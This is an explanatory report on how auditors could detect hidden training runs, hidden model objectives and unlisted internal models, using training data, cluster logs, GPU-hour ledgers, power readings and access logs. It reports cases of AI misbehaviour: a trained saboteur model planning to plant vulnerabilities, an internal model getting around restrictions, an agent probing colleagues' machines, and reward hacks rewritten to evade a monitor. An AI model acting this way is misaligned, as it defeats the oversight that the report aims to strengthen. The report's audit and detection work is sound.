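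According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system to automatically detect reinforcement learning in which the model scoring each attempt could read the trained model's reasoning. OpenAI used it to scan past runs and found that this had happened in some of the training for recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected scoring model had handled 1.5% of attempts.

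In its earlier post about Anthropic, Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently preventing this, noting that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. Redwood was a well-informed outside group, and its conclusion was reasonable given how the models behaved and what it had heard about staff working hard on the problem. The training records later contradicted that conclusion.

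The records were much less informative about whether the mistake had done any harm. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores, and that a measure of how well people could monitor the models stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and saw no effect on that measure. Redwood's reviewer said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern from the discovery. A weak effect could still matter over a very large amount of training, and OpenAI did not publish the amount because it is commercially sensitive. The reviewer added that the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected it to reassure people.

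These are the best real examples of training records contradicting what people believed about a model's training, but the companies found the mistakes themselves and chose to publish them. Nobody was trying to hide the faulty code. Someone who wanted to hide a reward rule would have reason to keep it out of the shared code that a scan like OpenAI's examines.

### Does seeing the training data help?

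The best-known evidence comes from an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). One group trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find out what it was.

The objective was to exploit flaws in a reward model, which scores answers during training. The organisers invented the flaws, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained the model to produce answers that fit these supposed preferences. They then trained it not to reveal this. Depending on their access, the teams could test the model's behaviour, examine its internal workings, and search the training data.

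Several teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper on preventing severe harm from AI, reports that these teams relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without the data failed. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, contrast a team that had both the model's weights and its training data with a team that could only send the model questions and read its replies. Because the one team that failed lacked both the weights and the data, its failure can't show how much the data alone mattered.

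The game was also easier than a real case might be for anyone who could search the data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3, a model with public weights, and released its training data. The first stage of training used invented documents that described 52 flaws in reward models. An auditor who found a few of these documents would have had a plain description of what the model had learned to exploit. Someone who wanted to train a model to favour an executive would not need to include such a description in the dataset.

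Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gets around this by having AI agents play it repeatedly. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the figure rose to 42%. They found that the keys to winning were tools for examining the model's internal workings and a search of the training data by meaning instead of exact words. They had also used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may be higher than the agents would achieve on a new case.

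The public replica gives some idea of how an audit goes without the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several ways of getting the model to reveal its objective through conversation or unusual prompts, and almost none worked after the final stage of training. One prompting method had produced a relevant hint in 11.4% of samples from the original model but produced almost none from the replica. The model's internal activity was more promising, since one pattern appeared whenever the model exploited a flaw. But no teams repeated the game with the replica, so the researchers did not know whether this pattern would have led anyone to the objective.

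A larger set of test cases supports the same conclusion. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI agent various tools for identifying the behaviours. None of the tools gave access to the training data. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's guesses, up to ten, was correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best tool. Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The behaviour was harder to identify in models that had learned it from examples, which are closer to what the employee in the invented case has alleged.

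Auditors without the training data do better when a model doesn't try to hide its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an AI agent correctly classified all five within two hours. The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries of thousands of sessions obscured the incriminating ones.

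Nobody has yet properly measured how much training records add to an audit. Goyal and colleagues measured how an audit's success changes with access to the model's internals, the number of questions the auditor may ask and the auditor's computing power, and they suggest that the same method could cover documentation and logs. For now, the case for data access rests mainly on one game, replays of it by AI agents, and the common-sense expectation that undisclosed training is easier to find when auditors can inspect the training data.

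An auditor who has traced the model's ancestry can also combine the two approaches. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes giving an AI agent the fine-tuning dataset and the model from before and after fine-tuning. The agent looks for worrying patterns in the data, asks both models related questions and rates the risk. The proposal is meant to help companies catch customers who fine-tune their models maliciously. For the run on 14 March, an auditor would have the same three items: the executive dataset, Checkpoint C and Checkpoint D.

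### What a reading of the data can miss

A random sample can miss relevant examples if the dataset contains too few of them. Suppose someone put 300 documents about the executive into a collection of ten million. An auditor who reads 1,000 at random has about a 3% chance of seeing any of them, and would need to read about 100,000 for a 95% chance. The auditor would have to test separately whether 300 documents would be enough to change the model.

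Good lineage records can avoid the sampling problem. If the company kept a hash of every file in the version of the dataset it declared, the auditor can compare that list with the files the run actually used. The comparison would reveal the 300 extra documents however large the collection was. This fails if the documents were in the declared version from the beginning, or if nobody kept the list.

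The auditor can also have a model read everything, as the investigators at OpenAI did with their transcripts. Anthropic tested a main component of the system that monitors its reinforcement learning on known bad examples. The system reliably flagged several datasets that earlier research had shown cause wider misbehaviour. It also caught about 90% of the tested ways of cheating on a task often enough to treat them as a severe problem. But when Mythos Preview rewrote the examples over several rounds and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the tested cheats fell below that level. Anthropic considered this test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against the monitor. That argument is reasonable if the concern is an accident of training, but weaker if the suspect is an employee who can also use the monitor.

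According to Anthropic's report, one possible source of trouble is data in which each item looks harmless but the whole collection teaches the model something undesirable, for instance because it is unbalanced. A simple case would be five thousand accurate and favourable answers about one executive, with no unfavourable ones. An auditor who checked them one at a time might approve every one.

Training on model-written text creates a further difficulty, because the new model can pick up habits from the model that wrote the text. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models early in its training. Those models had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that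 training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains, though the paper treats this ability as an imperfect measure of how hard the model is to monitor. If an earlier model had a fault, an auditor may need to trace its output to every model that learned from it.

The saboteur experiment shows that a finished dataset can omit the instruction that explains its purpose. To produce training examples, Treutlein and colleagues instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic's work and let it reason privately about how. They then deleted the instruction and the private reasoning, and trained on what remained. Some of the remaining transcripts still contained obvious sabotage.

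One of the resulting models later completed the words "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to insert vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems. The researchers thought this might be subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's output that seems unrelated to the trait. They were not sure, and the visible sabotage in the transcripts is a more ordinary explanation. If traits do pass between models this way, an auditor could read every line of a dataset and find nothing wrong, but a record of which model wrote the text would still give a reason to investigate.

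The auditor should therefore ask for both the data and the script that generated it. In the invented case, the 5,000 answers about the executive might all be true and politely worded, but the script would contain the instruction given to the internal model. An instruction to "correct these false statements" would suggest a very different purpose from one to "make readers trust this person".

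## Can computing-cluster records show that every training run is accounted for?

Every training run uses chip time, even if nobody recorded its inputs, and a company's chips can supply a limited number of hours each month. An auditor who could account for all those hours would rule out a secret run. In practice, an auditor can account for enough of them to rule out a very large secret run on the machines that the records cover. A fine-tune can be too small to notice in the totals, so the auditor has to look for it among individual jobs.

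### What a scheduler records

Slurm and Kubernetes are two widely used job schedulers. *sacct*, a manual page from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, lists what a job record can contain. The main fields are the user, the account (usually a team or project), the machines, the resources the job received, its start and end times, its final state, and an exit code, a number indicating whether the program ended normally. The record can also include the command that submitted the job and the folder it ran in. Slurm keeps a copy of the job's script only if an administrator has turned on that option.

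For the invented fine-tune, the record might show that an engineer started a job on 14 March on 32 machines with eight GPUs each, under a project called "dialogue-tuning", and that it ended normally 39 hours later. The job used 256 × 39, or about 10,000, GPU-hours. These fields don't include the dataset or the starting checkpoint, but the submission command may point to the run configuration, which should list both.

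An honest employee who exports these records with the default settings could hand over only a tiny fraction of them. By default, Slurm's query tool covers only jobs since midnight on the cluster where the person runs the query and, for an ordinary user, only that person's own jobs. If a job went back into the queue and ran again, the tool normally shows only the latest attempt. The auditor should therefore specify the dates, clusters, users and repeated attempts to include, and keep a copy of the exact query.

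Kubernetes keeps much less history unless the company sets it up to keep more. According to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver*, Kubernetes deletes its event messages after an hour by default, and it logs requests to the cluster only if an administrator has chosen a file for the log. Kubernetes' *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs* also describes a setting that deletes the entry for a finished job after a fixed time. A company can still keep good records by copying job details into a separate database, but the auditor has to find out whether it did.

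### The GPU-hour ledger

A GPU-hour ledger starts with the total time that the chips could have worked and assigns every hour to a use. Suppose the invented company has 10,000 GPUs. March has 744 hours, so the total is 7.44 million GPU-hours. The ledger might look like this:

| Use in March | GPU-hours | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | 4,900,000 | Run configurations and checkpoints |
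| Declared experiments and tests | 1,000,000 | Project lists and saved results |
| Serving models to users | 700,000 | Deployment records |
| Failed jobs that produced nothing | 300,000 | Error logs |
| Broken machines and maintenance | 220,000 | Repair records |
| Idle time | 290,000 | Activity and power readings |
| Unexplained | 30,000 | Individual job records |
| **Total** | **7,440,000** | The inventory of chips |

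Slurm can roughly account for a cluster's time. SchedMD's *sreport*, the manual page for its reporting tool, describes a report that divides this time into allocated, down, down for planned reasons, idle, and "planned", which means that machines stood empty while the scheduler waited to fit a job onto them. The tool counts CPU time by default, so the auditor has to request GPU time. The company then has to divide the allocated time between training, experiments and serving, which is most of the work.

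The total needs a separate check because Slurm's report covers only the machines that Slurm manages, and only for the periods when they belonged to the cluster. If the company bought 10,000 GPUs and registered 9,000 of them, the ledger could balance even if the other 1,000 were being used for something else. The auditor should therefore take the total from purchase and installation records and ask about any machines missing from Slurm's report.

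Auditors can easily misread failed jobs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) examined six months of records from two Shanghai AI Laboratory clusters with a total of 4,704 GPUs. About 40% of jobs failed, and completed jobs used only 20 to 30% of the GPU resources, so an auditor who looked only at completed jobs would have missed most of the computing. A pretraining job that crashes after 20 hours has still trained the model up to its last checkpoint, so the hours up to that checkpoint count as part of the training run, and only work that nobody could use counts as failed.

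Idle time is also worth checking, because the scheduler only records jobs that it assigned. Hu and colleagues found that an idle GPU in their clusters drew about 60 watts, while more than a fifth of the GPUs in one cluster drew over 400 watts. If the scheduler lists a machine as idle on the night of 14 March but power readings show heavy use of its chips, somebody started a job outside the scheduler. The auditor would want to know about that job, even though an engineer repairing the machine might have had a good reason to run it.

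In the example, the unexplained remainder is only 0.4% of the total, but that is enough for three fine-tunes of 10,000 GPU-hours each. Even a remainder of zero would not show that every training run is accounted for, because the invented job has a project name and could already be counted among the declared experiments.

### What Meta's figures show

Meta published unusually detailed figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights released in July 2024. Outsiders can use these figures to check a declared run. According to Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the main stage of pretraining used 15.6 trillion tokens.

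A common rule says that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Two of these produce the prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the weights. NVIDIA gives the peak speed of an H100, the chip that Meta used, as 989 trillion operations a second in the relevant number format. Meta's chips achieved between 38% and 43% of their peak, depending on the setup. At 40%, the calculation is:

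- operations: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25
- useful speed of each GPU: 0.40 × 989 trillion ≈ 396 trillion operations a second
- time: 3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 396 trillion ≈ 96 billion GPU-seconds, or about 26.6 million GPU-hours

Meta's model card, a short public description of the model, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours. The difference is about 4.2 million, or 14% of the reported figure.

Several ordinary causes could explain this gap. Meta says that useful training took more than 90% of the elapsed time, so crashes, restarts and other delays could account for as many as 3 million GPU-hours. After the main stage, Meta trained the model on about 800 billion more tokens to handle longer texts. By the same rule, at 38% of peak speed, this adds about 1.4 million GPU-hours. The true figure is probably higher, because the rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text.

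That omission also matters a little in the main stage. NVIDIA's operation count for the same model is about 9% higher per token than the rule gives, assuming sequences of 8,192 tokens. The difference could add another 2.4 million GPU-hours, depending on how Meta counted operations when it measured its chips' speed. The reported total may also include some of the six rounds of fine-tuning.

Together these explanations account for more than the gap, so there is no reason to suspect that it hides anything. But the calculation is too imprecise to exclude a hidden run. Lowering the assumed speed from 43% to 38% of peak raises the estimate from 24.8 million to 28 million GPU-hours. A fine-tune of 10,000 GPU-hours is about 0.03% of Meta's reported total, and more than 400 such runs would fit in the gap. Even the main pretraining phase of the 32-billion-weight Olmo model would fit four times.

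The calculation is more useful for checking whether a declared run needed the time assigned to it. If Meta's records had assigned 60 million GPU-hours to this run, the auditor would have reason to ask what the other half was used for. The ledger is more precise because it adds up the hours the scheduler measured, while the calculation estimates them from the size of the model. A hidden run of a million GPU-hours would be noticeable in a complete ledger unless somebody had labelled it as something else.

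Meta's report also shows that a legitimate training run can be interrupted often. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, about one every three hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, and only three required significant work by people. An auditor might find one entry for this period or several hundred, depending on how the scheduler treats restarts.

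Meta also used only part of the cluster for the run, up to 16,000 of about 24,000 GPUs. The other 8,000 could have supplied about 10 million GPU-hours in those 54 days. An auditor who had accounted for every hour of the Llama run would still have to find out what the other GPUs were doing.

### Can an auditor recognise a training job?

Auditors can also identify a job by its behaviour, since its name and project may be wrong. In large-scale training, many machines repeatedly work on the same batch and combine their results, so they send one another regular bursts of data. A served model answers requests as they arrive, so its activity varies with when people use it. Small experiments and tests often fit on a single machine and send little data to others.

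| Work | Typical duration | Size | Traffic between machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Weeks or months, often as many shorter jobs | Often over 100 GPUs, and sometimes thousands | Heavy bursts at regular intervals |
| Fine-tuning | Hours to days | One machine to hundreds of GPUs | Similar bursts if it uses several machines |
| Tests of a model | Minutes | Usually fewer than four GPUs | Little |
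| Serving | Continuous | Rises and falls with demand | Irregular |

In the newer of the two Shanghai clusters, pretraining accounted for 3.2% of jobs and 94% of GPU time, while tests of models accounted for 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of GPU time. The cluster ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in six months, so an auditor could explain 94% of the GPU time by examining roughly 640 jobs. But if the cluster was fully busy, the remaining 6% could have amounted to more than 600,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 60 fine-tunes of the size in the invented case.

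Duration alone is a poor way to identify pretraining jobs. They lasted longest, but their median duration was less than ten times that of other kinds of job, and fewer than 5% of jobs in either cluster ran for more than a day. Network use can also be misleading. In the older cluster, pretraining took 69.5% of the GPU time, yet the network connections were idle more than 60% of the time. An auditor should therefore look for a repeated pattern of traffic rather than constant heavy use.

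The records are also a limited guide to AI companies in 2026, because they date from 2023 and exclude serving, which the laboratory did on a separate cluster. Hu and colleagues sorted the jobs by the division that ran them and by details such as job names. This is fine for studying how a cluster works, but an auditor who suspects that someone mislabelled a job needs a method that doesn't rely on the label.

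In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a program to tell training from other workloads using nine routine readings taken from each GPU once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, the program was right 98.2% of the time, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised jobs. The readings contain no code, data or weights, so a company might be more willing to share them than its run configurations.

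Even an accurate program can produce many false alarms when training jobs are rare. This one wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. At the same error rates, if only the 640 pretraining jobs among the Shanghai cluster's 20,000 jobs were training, it would flag about 630 jobs correctly and about 590 wrongly. The auditor could quickly dismiss many of the flagged jobs, since a two-minute job on one GPU is unlikely to be an important training run. But the company may not have readings as frequent as the program needs. The Shanghai clusters stored theirs every 15 seconds, or only about eight times during a two-minute job.

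Power measurements can provide a check that doesn't rely on the company's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used the power draw of a single H200 GPU to distinguish training, other uses of AI models and unrelated computing with 97% accuracy, even for models not used to develop the method. The method required a special probe taking ten million readings a second, so an auditor could not apply it to jobs that finished before the probe was installed.

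A meter for the whole building is more practical. Meta noticed that when tens of thousands of GPUs paused or resumed together, the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to find the regular rhythm of training in such measurements. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It needs at least two readings a second, so electricity bills are not detailed enough. A fine-tune on a few machines would also produce a much weaker signal than the runs Meta observed.

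These methods may become less reliable as training changes. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which can look a lot like serving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and use may become harder to separate as the two converge. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for a large number of chips, steady work near their top speed and particular communication patterns. These are signs of training at the largest scale, but a small fine-tune could lack all three.

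Even a perfect classifier would show only that a job was training, not whether the company had declared it. The secret fine-tune would look like any legitimate fine-tune of similar size. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a list of declared runs with the job numbers for each. They can then remove those jobs from the full set, sort the rest by GPU-hours and check the submission commands and scripts to see what each one did. In the invented case, this would lead from an unmatched job on 14 March to a run configuration that lists the executive dataset.

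### Computing that the ledger can miss

Rented computing is the most obvious omission, because a job on a cloud provider's machines may never appear in the company's own scheduler. The cloud records may also be short-lived. On clusters managed by Amazon's cloud service, job records last by default as long as the cluster exists, according to AWS's *defaultPurgeTimeInDays*. If an engineer rented a cluster in March and deleted it in April, an auditor in June might find no job records. The company's central payment ledger would narrow this gap, since it should list every cloud bill and the account that incurred it. A bill can show how many GPU-hours the company bought, but not how it used them. The auditor can also ask the provider directly.

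A similar problem arises when another legal entity owns the machines. A subsidiary, joint venture or research partner may run its own cluster with its own scheduler, and an agreement to examine "the company" may not cover it. A central register of the whole corporate group's chips, with serial numbers, locations and owners, would help the auditor find these clusters, as would any agreement that gives the company time on someone else's machines. Without such a register, the auditor could correctly conclude that every run on the parent company's cluster was accounted for, but miss a run on a subsidiary's cluster.

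Mislabelled projects are harder to find because their hours are already in the ledger. Sometimes the cause is administrative. When a company moves a team to a different account in Slurm, the team's earlier usage stays under the old one, so a report on the new account leaves it out. An engineer may also reuse an old project name to save time. A central register of approved runs would help if every job had to carry a run number from it and someone other than the engineer kept it. The auditor could then compare each run's approved purpose with the job's configuration and saved checkpoints.

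Old job records may also have been deleted. Slurm never deletes them by default, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, but a company can set an age at which it does. The company can keep usage totals for longer than the individual records, so an auditor might learn that a project used 400,000 GPU-hours in March but be unable to tell which jobs used them. Slurm archives job records before deleting them only if the company turns that on.

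On Kubernetes, the period can be much shorter. Datadog's *Logs for API server audits should be retained for 30 days* recommends keeping request logs for at least 30 days, or for whatever period suits the business. A company that kept them for only the recommended minimum would have lost the log of a 14 March job by mid-April.

Companies have little technical reason to delete basic job records so soon. The two Shanghai clusters produced about 1.1 million of them in six months, which an ordinary database can hold. Nielsen (2025), in *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table*, describes a site that never deletes job information and has records of every job going back years. The stored scripts take up much more room, but *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05* reports that a 2026 version of Slurm lets administrators delete them separately.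 A company can therefore delete the scripts and keep the rest, although the script is often what an auditor would most like to read. A central archive outside the cluster, with a written deletion schedule, would leave fewer gaps in the records and show whether a missing record had been deleted on schedule.

Jobs that AI agents launch can also be hard to attribute. If an agent works through an engineer's account, the scheduler may list the engineer as the user, even if the engineer never knew about the job. The auditor could then blame the wrong person, or accept "the agent did it" as an explanation without being able to test it. A central register of agents would help by linking each job to the agent that started it, the transcript of that session and the person who gave the agent its task. An auditor could then check whether somebody had asked the agent to fine-tune the model on the executive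 dataset or whether the agent had done so without being asked while working on another task.

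## What do configuration histories and access logs reveal about models used only inside the company?

A model that only a few people use takes so little serving capacity that an auditor is unlikely to notice it in the totals. But each request to it passes through several of the company's systems, most of which can record it. An auditor can combine these records to work out which models were running, what instructions they had and which accounts used them.

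### The path of a request

Suppose an engineer at the invented company uses an internal chat page to ask a model to summarise a document. The details vary between companies, but the request usually goes through similar stages. An identity check confirms which account the engineer is using. A gateway, the shared entry point for requests, checks that the account may use the model. A routing rule then chooses the model, for instance by sending everyone in the research group to a newer version. The software adds the system prompt and passes everything to a model server, a machine or group of machines with the weights loaded. The server produces the answer, and the company may store the exchange as a transcript.

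| Stage | What it can record | What affects how long the record lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Account, device, network address and time | Entries are small, and security teams want them for investigating old break-ins |
| Gateway | Account or key, time and the model requested | Every request adds an entry, so the log grows quickly |
| Routing rule | The rule that applied and the model it chose | Old rules can stay in version control indefinitely, but the log of individual choices may not |
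| System prompt | The version that the request received | The same is true of old prompts and the log of who received them |
| Model server | The weights loaded, start and stop times, and errors | Engineers mostly need this for recent faults, and it may disappear with the server |
| Transcript | The full text | Transcripts are large, and privacy promises may require the company to delete them early |

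Companies decide how long to keep records of internal use, and AI developers publish little about these periods. Two cases give minimum figures. In December 2023, Google could still search an engineer's network activity from May 2022, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes transcripts that the company identified in August and that included an incident from January. Neither case shows how long a company keeps model server logs, which may be the first records deleted. An auditor investigating events from months earlier should therefore ask which records will expire soonest.

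The records are much easier to combine if the gateway gives each request a unique number and every later stage stores it. Otherwise the auditor has to match entries by time, which is unreliable on a busy server. The auditor should also compare the gateway's count of requests with the server's own count, because engineers testing a model may connect to its server directly, bypassing the gateway.

### What a configuration history can establish

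A useful configuration history contains the exact change, its author, its approver, and the times at which someone approved it and at which it reached the servers. Those two times can be days apart, and a company may give a change to 5% of users before everyone else. The invented company's history might include these entries:

| Time | Change | Author | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March, 10:40 | The public product now uses Checkpoint D | Engineer 1 | Engineer 2 |
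| 2 April, 21:02 | Requests for "assistant-x" from group G go to server T-17 | Engineer 1 | None |
| 9 April, 16:15 | Group G gains one more account | Engineer 1 | None |

The second entry identifies a server to examine and a group of possible users. The missing approval is less informative, because engineers often make urgent repairs before asking for approval. The third entry gave someone access to "assistant-x" without changing the routing rule. A company may keep group memberships and routing rules in different systems, so the auditor has to ask for both histories.

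An auditor can find out whether some people received a different model or different instructions by working out which rules applied to each account on each date and listing every departure from the default. At a large company, most of these will be ordinary experiments with a named owner and an end date. Some departures are more serious. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's contractors were using its models without a safeguard that the company applied elsewhere.

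The best-known public example of a prompt change involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in its replies on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that xAI did not identify the person.

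xAI could presumably give such a precise time because it had a record of the change. A record like that can separate a new instruction from other explanations, such as a fault in the model's training, and it normally includes the account that made the change. It would not show whether anyone else had asked for it. Even the time needs some care. xAI gave it in Pacific Standard Time, although California was on daylight time in May, so the change could have happened at 10:15 or 11:15 in Universal Time. An auditor looking for the person who was signed in at that moment would have to find out which.

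xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, as Engadget recalls. With the full history, an auditor could check whether the same account made both changes, or whether two people had used the same gap in the review process.

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. Outsiders can use these to date later changes and compare the wording, but they cannot confirm from a published prompt that the servers use that text, that every user receives it, or that no other stage adds further instructions. They also cannot learn from it about variants that only employees can use. Because publication began after the change on 14 May, the public still depends on xAI's account of what happened that night.

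The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible for a reply in which Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll. An auditor with access to an internal history could settle this by looking up which prompt was in use when Grok wrote the reply, then asking Grok the same question many times with and without the new instruction.

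### Does the reviewed version match the running one?

Britain had a similar problem with telephone equipment. In 2010, under an arrangement with the British government, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened a centre in Banbury to examine the security of its products used in UK networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff there needed a high level of government security clearance, and from 2014 a board led by a senior British intelligence official oversaw it.

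The centre's analysts could read Huawei's source code, but the equipment runs a binary, the machine-readable program that a compiler produces from that code. Building the same source code twice can give slightly different binaries, for example because each records when it was built. Their hashes then differ even if nobody has done anything wrong. To show that the code they have read is the code in use, analysts need a build process that gives the same result every time, or an explanation for every difference.

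For years, the UK board reviewing Huawei's equipment could not properly verify whether the source code it received matched the software in the equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *UK Report*. Identical hardware could also run different builds in different parts of a network. The government wanted repeatable builds for every Huawei product in the UK, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*.

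The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* reports some progress in 2020, when Huawei provided code for eight product builds that the centre could link to the deployed products. Huawei also committed to doing this for all official releases of its network products sold in the UK from that December. The centre had then been open for ten years, and the board considered its 39 staff world class. Progress depended less on their skill than on Huawei changing how it built its software.

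Model weights are easier to match than Huawei's software, because an auditor can compare hashes or repeat the conversion to a more compact format. But a model's answers also depend on its prompt, filters and settings. Like the analysts in Banbury, an auditor who reviews these in the company's files can't tell whether they are the versions that were actually used. A good solution is to have the server log, with every request, the hash of the weights and the version of everything else it used. Prompts often include the date or the user's name, which would make almost every request appear to have a new prompt, so the company should hash the fixed part separately.

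The auditor can also send test requests from an ordinary account and check which versions the server logged. This would show what ordinary users receive, but to learn what four people in a special group receive, the auditor needs the logs of those people's requests.

### Joining three records to find an unlisted model

To find a model that is missing from the company's list, the auditor can combine the logs showing who or what read the stored weights, which servers loaded them, and which accounts called those servers. Each log is ambiguous on its own, because a read might be a backup, a server might load a model that nobody then used, and a request log may contain only a name such as "assistant-x", which engineers can assign to any weights.

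In the invented case, the auditor takes all the reads from April and removes scheduled backups and reads of files on the declared list, which leaves one unexplained read. At 21:07 on 2 April, server T-17 read an entire file whose hash matches no declared checkpoint. The server's log shows that it finished loading the file at 21:20 and served it until 18:00 on 30 April. T-17 was serving the released model before that, so the auditor must count only the 2,060 requests that arrived between those two times.

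| Account | Requests | What the auditor still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | 610 | Whether a person or an agent sent them |
| Employee 2 | 420 | The same |
| Employee 3 | 150 | The same |
| "demo", a shared account | 320 | Who was using it |
| "nightly-check", an automated account | 560 | Who set it up and who reads the results |

The automated account sent the same 20 questions on each of 28 nights, so it probably doesn't represent another user. The identity log shows that people signed in to "demo" from two laptops, one belonging to Employee 2 and the other to someone not yet in the table. That makes four people, as the employee alleged. The auditor has good evidence that an unlisted model existed and that accounts or laptops belonging to four people were used to access it, but no evidence yet that anybody meant to hide it.

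The four might work on a safety team. Researchers sometimes give a model a hidden loyalty on purpose, as Lamerton and Roger did, to find out whether tests can detect it. If this team had trained a variant to favour the executive, that would explain the nightly questions and the variant's absence from a list of products. It would also explain the small group, since a sensible company would restrict access to such a model.

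The auditor can check this explanation. A real test should have a plan and an approval from before 2 April, saved results, and transcripts made up mostly of test questions. If the transcripts show the four people using the variant to draft contracts and board papers, the explanation is much weaker. A test also wouldn't explain why the released model learned from the executive dataset.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work by itself for long periods, that a limited number of staff could use. OpenAI paused access after the model got around restrictions, then restored limited access with new safeguards. An auditor can use a pause like this to test the access logs. They should contain no ordinary staff requests to the model while access was off, and any that appear need an explanation.

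Auditors can spot an unusual read of the weights more easily when few accounts have access to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also began requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, which makes the access log more likely to identify the right service.

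The search can still miss a copy of the weights that someone keeps outside the main storage system, or a server that a partner runs. It also depends on the logs being genuine, which the auditor has to test separately.

### When a genuine log points to the wrong person

An access log records which account or API key made a request, and the auditor has to infer who was using it. An API key is a code that lets software send requests to a model. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain one. The Next Web reports that they used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic learned of it and closed it the same day.

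In access logs, as with cluster jobs, an auditor can mistake an agent's actions for an employee's. OpenAI describes a minor incident in which a resource went missing and an agent connected to other machines assigned to its owner without a good reason. It also tried to reach other employees' machines, but failed. If the log listed only the owner's account, an auditor might think the owner had tried to access colleagues' machines.

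The Ding case shows that even a record of physical access can mislead. Ding was a Google engineer who worked on software for the company's AI chips. According to the indictment, employees had to scan a badge to enter Google's buildings, and the company compared these scans with the network addresses from which employees signed in. In December 2023, the badge log recorded Ding entering his American office on days when he was in China.

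Investigators then watched camera footage from the entrance and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this to make it look as though he was at work. Every entry in the badge log correctly recorded a scan of Ding's badge, but the scans didn't establish where Ding was.

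A jury convicted Ding in 2026. In August a judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld his conviction for stealing trade secrets, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

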